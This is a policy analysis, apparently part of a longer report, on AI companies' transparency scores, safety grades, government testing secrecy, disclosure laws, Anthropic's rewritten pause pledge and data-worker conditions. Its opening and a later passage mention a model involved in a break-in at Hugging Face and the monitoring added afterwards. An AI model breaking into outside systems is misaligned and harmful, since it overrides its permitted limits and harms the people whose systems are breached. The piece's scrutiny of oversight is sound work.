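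The two organisations had less success investigating OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. They had six days on site and could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant computer systems. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site does not help much if there are too few evaluators or they cannot see the evidence.

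Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have a continuous presence and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Companies could remove sensitive information from the reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. A permanent team could develop new tests between releases, so a problem like the one Apollo met would be less likely to surface for the first time days before a launch. The team would also see more trade secrets, so Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor.

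Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. These promises are voluntary, whereas laws provide for on-site inspectors at nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. A new Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it. The audits will be mandatory, but the companies will still choose and pay their auditors, much as New York's drivers choose their garages.

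## What companies disclose, scored over time

Until independent audits begin, outsiders know little about an AI company's work beyond what it publishes. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tracked these disclosures since 2023 in an annual index of companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind many products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers 13 companies.

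The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In 2025, 34 covered what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 covered the model itself, including tests for dangerous abilities, and 36 covered its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week to respond, and their corrections and additions raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

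Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for publishing its risk tests when it releases a model, which only four did. The total therefore measures how many things a company discloses, but not how much they matter for safety.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. No 2026 edition appears to be out yet.

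| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Both |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Both |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Both |
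| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Both |

### How much of the fall is real

The 17-point fall exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed, because the researchers did not score the same companies in both years. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. On these figures, the newcomers account for about half of the fall, the nine continuing companies for about 6 points and the departures for about 3.

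Even those 6 points may reflect harder indicators rather than less disclosure. The researchers kept nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they deliberately made several harder to satisfy. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point by clearly describing any several of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking only for the five largest sources of each kind of data, so it is hard to know how much the changes lowered scores overall.

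Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may also have lowered their scores. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, while those that left the reports to the researchers averaged 25. Less open companies may be less willing to write a report, but writing one also lets a company release information nobody could have found elsewhere. Mistral's flagship model had also changed, from one anyone could download to one the company kept closed.

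The falling participation is itself a sign of less openness, and it doesn't depend on the choice of indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they used to share. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta gave the number of chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. Wan and colleagues offer these as examples and do not count how often companies started or stopped disclosing something, so the examples don't show how large the decline was.

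### Priorities or pressure

In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), four of the researchers conclude that disclosure depends primarily on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, more than on industry-wide pressure. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, a gap that would be unlikely if conditions in the industry forced companies to be secretive.

They also found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses disclosed much more, averaging 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. A business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and tests. Competition for business customers therefore probably increases disclosure.

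But IBM is a poor test of whether racing causes secrecy, because it is not competing to build the most capable model. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model, and rivals would gain little by copying it. A better test is to compare companies that were all trying to build frontier models. The table below gives their points in three areas of the 2025 index, with IBM for comparison.

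| Company | Computing power (out of 9) | Risks (out of 5) | Safeguards built into the model (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | 9 | 5 | 4 |

All five frontier companies disclosed almost nothing about computing power, as we would expect if they were hiding it from one another. Google told the researchers that exact figures could give competitors an idea of its methods. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". The companies disclosed similarly little about training data, but fear of copyright lawsuits would explain this equally well.

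Competition explains the safety columns less easily. OpenAI and Anthropic earned seven of the ten points for risks and safeguards, and xAI earned none, although all three were in the same race. In some race models, the weaker competitors cut the most corners. That could explain the scores of Meta and xAI, which were arguably behind in 2025, but not why Google, which wasn't behind, earned only three points. The researchers' explanation, that some companies simply care more about disclosure, fits these two columns better.

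Competition also affects which results companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which help sell the models. A company without rivals would have less need to advertise its scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are more reluctant to publish risk tests because the results could expose them to lawsuits.

### Reports that came late or not at all

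Three releases in 2025 drew attention to missing system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned whether the delay was consistent with Google's public commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4.

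A late model card is better evidence of haste than a missing one. Google and xAI were evidently willing to publish their cards, so they could have waited a few weeks and released each model and its card together. Competition is a plausible reason for not waiting, although a company might give the paperwork low priority even without rivals. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1 was about which models deserve one, and does not suggest that it ran out of time.

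Since January 2026, California law has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. Developers still differ a lot in their general openness. In mid-2026, a panel of experts gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI a B− for sharing information and xAI a D.

### Grades from an advocacy group

Those grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

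Seven outside experts, mostly professors, then graded the companies from A to F in the areas that matched their expertise. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so each expert decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores. In the overall score, 4 is an A, 2 is a C and 0 is an F.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for information sharing |
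|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− |

OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had lower overall grades than in the previous edition, from December 2025, and Meta had a higher one. The institute had since added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so changes in the scoring criteria may again explain part of the difference.

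The panel gave the top three companies their best grades for information sharing and their worst for preparing for the most extreme risks, where none scored above a D+.

Some indicators reflect the institute's own agenda. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can reject that policy and still be completely open about its models. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, also leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades strengthen the case for regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed or whether a few harsh graders lowered the averages.

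The ranking is probably more trustworthy than the grades. Eight of the nine companies also appear in the 2025 transparency index, and both indexes put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three of those eight. The grades have no comparable check, because whether the best company deserves a C+ or a B+ depends on how much safety the experts think an A requires.

The institute acknowledges a more basic problem: it relies mainly on what companies disclose and finds it hard to tell bad practice from poor transparency. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing could get the same grade as one that hardly tested them. The grades also don't measure competitive pressure, though the institute did find that four leading developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some of them citing competitors.

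### Secrecy about government tests

Government testers could make up for some of what companies leave out, but in 2026 the US government began testing more models and publishing less. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Until then, the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had published some of its evaluations.

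A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The Journal cited several people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo, also relying on the Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the order. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, adds that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

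The White House has been just as secretive about its voluntary testing framework. It told companies about the contents but had no plans to tell the public, as Forlini (2026) reported. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and a lawsuit:

- The framework was expected to set rules for government access to models up to 30 days before release, and the executive order behind it makes the tests of hacking ability classified, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
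- It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it clearly defines neither of those conditions. Sources also told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it excludes open models.
- In September the government released 132 pages of records after the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.
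- By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, so the government could get as much time as the European code recommends for most tests. But "up to 30 days" could also mean three days, and the public cannot find out how long the testers had with a particular model.

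Government officials imposed this secrecy, and national security is a good reason for some of it, so competition between companies is not the obvious cause. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its models to pass them. Neither reason justifies hiding which models the framework covers.

Rivalry with China may have played a part in the halt to public reports, but the halt also had a drawback for the United States in that rivalry. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), Senator Ted Budd pointed out that the centre had published security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses to avoid them. He asked Cairncross and another White House official to let the centre publish its research where possible, and argued that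 published findings also help other researchers and the companies themselves.

### What disclosure laws require

Three states passed laws requiring more disclosure from companies while the federal government was publishing less. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. The law also protects whistleblowers.

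New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is trivial for a company that size, so the embarrassment of breaking the law may matter more. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, compulsory from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

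*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. Legislators who act early may write bad rules because they know too little about the risks, but waiting for better evidence could leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose evidence about those safeguards, and gives government bodies the power to check it. Later laws can then draw on what the government learns.

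Laws like these could also weaken the competitive reason for secrecy. If only one company publishes its test results, it may give rivals useful information or material for their advertising, but if every company has to publish, each also learns something about the others. This only works among companies that the law covers, so it would not reassure an American developer whose main worry was a Chinese rival that disclosed nothing.

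There is little evidence so far on what the laws have achieved. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or expanded safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests the laws had some effect, although several of these companies had frameworks well before any law required them. Its panel also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable risk thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

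In the 2025 transparency index, companies that had signed at least part of the European code scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't. This gap doesn't by itself show that the code increased disclosure. The code appeared while the researchers were already scoring, and Wan and colleagues think it had not yet affected disclosure. More open companies may also have been readier to sign. IBM alone accounts for most of the gap, which shrinks to about 4 points without it.

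The European Union's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, should provide a better test. In the 2025 index, companies earned 15% of the points for describing the properties of their data, and eight of the 13 earned none. Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to raise scores in the next edition. If companies that had not described their data start to do so, and companies the law doesn't cover do not, the law will be the most likely reason.

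Requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks is less useful if they can choose what to promise in them. Under SB 53, a developer can replace its framework with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

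## Safety pledges rewritten with reference to competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the published policy that links levels of danger in its models to the safeguards it will add. The new version dropped a pledge to pause, and Anthropic cited competitors as a reason. A company's own explanation is the most direct evidence that competition changed a decision, because outsiders can only guess at motives from testing dates and disclosure scores. But this evidence isn't neutral, since a company can also use its rivals as a convenient excuse.

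### The old pledge and its exceptions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

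The pledge always had an exception for the behaviour of others, and Anthropic widened it in 2024.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it thought necessary |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer had crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit the overall danger and press the US government to regulate |
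| 3.0, February 2026 | Whenever its leaders think the benefits justify the risks, as long as it keeps its existing protections. It must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations |

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors, because it would then keep the weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones it would have kept under the old policy.

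### What took its place

Anthropic cut promises about future safeguards but did not remove any safeguard it was already using. It still promises to keep the filters and security controls it introduced in 2025 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. But it no longer promises, for example, to achieve alone the security needed to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, and now recommends that level of security for the whole industry.

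Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added new duties. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic may argue that its models add little danger because competitors' models would exist anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

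Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey in a review that this rule did not require. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review and veto the choice of reviewer. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, though at least 200 employees must still see them.

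Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of them in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. This suggests that non-binding goals can still lead to safety work. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, and none of them requires it to stop.

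### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out, in three cases, how Anthropic's obligations depend on other developers. The wording of these cases has not changed since February, and version 3.4 was still the latest in early December, according to Anthropic (2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
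| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Reduce risk at least as much as those competitors, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation that most worries critics of the race. One such competitor is enough to cancel the duty in the second row, even if the others are careful. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so "clear evidence" that nobody else is close could be almost impossible to get.

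The duties to delay also cover fewer dangers than the old pledge. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help create a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger the duties. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests that the doubling may be close, although its estimate covered only well-defined tasks and the threshold concerns AI's abilities as a whole.

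In April, Anthropic added the sentence about pausing in other situations, after readers had found the text unclear. Anthropic (2026) says that it had always been free to pause. That is true of any company, but the old policy had value because it took away some of Anthropic's choice about whether to pause.

### Does pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore dropped the pledge because of a race it expected, before any competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and carrying on.

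Whether the argument works depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a powerful AI would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if built by Alder, which is careful, and a 20% chance if built by Birch, which is careless.

| | Neither pauses | Alder pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first company to succeed creates a danger, and each is equally likely to be first | 12.5% | 20% |
| Both companies build their AI, and either could cause a catastrophe | 24% | 20% |

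In the first case, Alder's pause increases the danger because it lets Birch win the race. In the second, it removes one of two dangers. Birch might also slow down once Alder is no longer chasing it. In Gan's model, the remaining companies slow down somewhat when one nearly stops. But the companies in that model are all equally careful, so it doesn't cover the case where the more careful one drops out.

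Another possible benefit of a pause, according to Williams and Freund, is that it would be a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and could push governments to act. A risk report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but defended a release would not have the same effect.

The argument also holds only if the company making it is more careful than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's panel did rank Anthropic first for safety. But most developers probably think they are more responsible than their competitors, and if they all reason this way, none will pause first.

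### Reason or excuse

Competition was not the only reason Anthropic gave. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also described these problems:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they end.
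- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

A company with no competitors would still have the problems with testing and security, and might well have rewritten its thresholds too. But it could respond by waiting, and would lose much less by doing so. These problems explain why Anthropic wanted a more flexible policy better than they explain why it dropped its pledge to pause. The political climate is harder to separate from the race, because governments put competitiveness first partly to stay ahead of other countries.

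In the appendix, Anthropic says that if no competitor were close, it would delay until it could make a strong case for safety. This fits the claim that competition was the reason for the rewrite. But the promise is easy to make, since the situation may never arise. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably ahead by April 2026, but a narrow lead is not enough to require a delay.

The timing of the change suggests another motive. One of the old thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and the duty to show that the company had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already started publishing similar reports voluntarily, so the change saved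 it little immediate work. Still, it said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. We would expect that of any company whose promise was about to become hard to keep, with or without a race.

Competition probably contributed to the loss of the pause pledge, because pausing hurts a company in large part by letting competitors get ahead. It is much less clear that Anthropic would have kept the rest of the old policy if it had no competitors.

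### A broken promise or an unworkable one

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz quotes his complaint that the company had benefited from the promise. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

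Anthropic can say that it never made an unconditional promise, because the text always contained the exceptions, but that defence is weak if its own staff presented the promise as firm. Mowshowitz concludes that people relied on the pledge and that breaking it will make later agreements harder, between companies and with governments. He also thinks it was better to admit the change in advance than to break the pledge quietly on the day of a release.

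Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how governments and competitors would behave, but that the new commitments still carried weight because outsiders could verify more of what it did. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, moved from a "rather negative" view to a more positive one. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought that keeping the pledge while relying on the exception would have given it a reason to play down the danger its models added. They preferred an honest policy with risk reports, but thought Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what others did, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

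They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. It planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and Amodei called for legislation in November.

Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for long and did itself real harm by pausing. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently pause releases without a binding pledge, though it can also decide when to resume them.

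### Competitor clauses elsewhere

OpenAI added a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard depend on what rivals do, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

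These conditions make OpenAI's clause narrower than Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI can weaken its safeguards only after a competitor releases something dangerous, while Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind.

In September 2026 OpenAI judged Astra to be the first of its models to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it was still applying the Preparedness Framework and required stronger safeguards for the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a substantial overhead to accept during a race. OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by then, so the competitor clause may change.

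According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's panel judged that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Similar changes at four companies suggest a shared cause. It could be competition, or it could be imitation, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

### How one clause could trigger another

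Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, both have strong safeguards, which score 10 on some scale. Each has a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards if the other's are worse, as long as it stays one point above the other. If each could see the other's safeguards accurately, neither would use the clause. But each keeps some of its safeguards secret, so its rival underestimates them by two points.

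| What happens | Alder's safeguards | Birch's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Both start out strong | 10 | 10 |
| Alder thinks Birch is at 8, and drops to 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Birch thinks Alder is at 7, and drops to 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Alder thinks Birch is at 6, and drops to 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Birch thinks Alder is at 5, and drops to 6 | 7 | 6 |

Each company believes it is still the more careful one, and each step adds only a little risk. The decline continues because the two-point error is bigger than the one-point margin. A two-point margin would stop it, as would an outside evaluator who could inspect both companies and report accurately on their safeguards.

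Clauses like Anthropic's could also keep safeguards weak from the start. If two companies each promise to delay only after the other has shown strong evidence of safety, both may wait for the other to go first. The same clauses could raise standards if one company strengthened its safeguards anyway and showed strong evidence of safety. The other would then have to match it or delay, unless a third company was close behind with weaker safeguards.

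## Surveys, testimony and lawsuits on data workers

Anthropic named competitors as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Companies rarely explain a data worker's pay or dismissal that openly, so evidence of any link to the AI race has to come from the details of each case.

### From developer to worker

Data workers sort pictures, flag violent posts, choose the better of two answers and try to provoke models into harmful replies. Some now also write tests. A computer can check whether software runs but not whether a financial analysis is good, so developers pay professionals to describe in detail what good work in their field looks like. Developers have spent billions of dollars on this, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about people who train AI to replace them.

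Developers usually buy this work from contractors. SOMO, a Dutch research group, linked Google and Microsoft to 15 suppliers each. Some suppliers, such as Sama and Telus Digital, hire people to work for a client. Others, such as Mercor and Scale AI, run platforms where a large pool of people take on one project or task at a time. A contractor may also hire through other companies. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies people to rate the answers of Google's AI. It uses at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity.

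Each company in the chain takes a share of the payment. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic raters who came through staffing firms earned about two thirds as much as their colleagues. The example below assumes that each company keeps a third, and adds unpaid hours. The starting price of $36 is invented, because contract prices are seldom public.

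| Stage | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| The developer pays the contractor | 36.00 |
| The contractor keeps a third and pays the staffing firm | 24.00 |
| The staffing firm keeps a third and pays the worker | 16.00 |
| Besides 29 paid hours a week, the worker spends 5 unpaid hours waiting for tasks | 13.65 |
| The worker also spends 3 unpaid hours a week on tasks that overrun | 12.54 |

The worker ends up with about a third of the original rate, which is less than Missouri's 2025 minimum wage of $13.75. The companies pay for managers, software and payroll taxes out of their shares, so those shares are not all profit.

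Overruns can cost a worker much more than this. A rater at Telus described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the rater got paid for five. At $14 an hour, a typical rate for Telus raters, that would work out to $7 per hour worked.

### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, is a report by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, which campaigns on the technology industry's social effects. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July that year and interviewed 15 of them.

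Workers earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned around $21. American independent contractors have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, so their higher rate also has to cover unpaid time. Only 22 workers had ever calculated their hourly pay with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

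| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| Waited at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Got paid when no tasks were available | 30% |
| Got no pay for tests to qualify for work | 53% |
| Got no pay for training | 26% |
| Had experienced a suspension, usually unpaid | 31% |
| Had health insurance from their employer | 23% |
| Had no mental health support from their employer | 62% |
| Relied on public assistance | 25% |

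Many respondents handled disturbing material. Seventy percent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for it, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. One Telus worker described watching videos of people dying and feared having no work after opting out.

These percentages may not hold for American data workers in general. The organisers shared the survey on social media and through worker networks, and people with complaints had more reason to fill it in. On the form, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the organisers also told participants that the results would support efforts to "build worker power". The wage figure is easier to believe than some of the others because it fits Fraizer's report that GlobalLogic paid its ordinary raters from $16 an hour and its "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or a doctorate, $20 or more.

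AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that the AI industry is "driving a race to the bottom for workers". A single survey can't establish this, because it doesn't show what the same jobs were like before the race. The little evidence on pay over time suggests the opposite. In 2023, when Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, raters of its search results won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. The union had campaigned for the raise, so the race may have had nothing to do with it, but evidently didn't prevent it.

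### Moderators and labellers in poorer countries

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), by Equidem, a group that investigates labour abuses, draws on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. They worked on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok and on AI models such as ChatGPT. Equidem reports post-traumatic stress, drug dependency, exploitative contracts and punishment for speaking out. According to Brookings, 76 workers in three of the countries described 60 incidents of psychological harm, including anxiety and depression, though one worker could have reported several incidents.

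The companies disputed some of this. Meta said it required contractors to provide trained counsellors on site at all hours, and OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The dispute is hard for outsiders to resolve because Equidem's witnesses feared reprisals and many had signed confidentiality agreements.

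Fairwork, a project at the University of Oxford, assesses companies against a common standard for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Brookings reports that Fairwork surveyed more than 700 workers on 15 online platforms and found that none did better than the "bare minimum". If the AI race were the main cause of these poor results, platforms that mostly supply frontier developers should do worse than the rest. Poor results at all 15 fit a more general problem with online piecework. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that the median worker earned $1.77 an hour on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace for small online tasks that Amazon opened in 2005.

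### The Kenyan cases

The best-known complaints come from Nairobi. In 2023, TIME magazine found that OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content, as Fraizer recounts. The contractors worked for Sama, a San Francisco-based company that also moderated Facebook for Meta.

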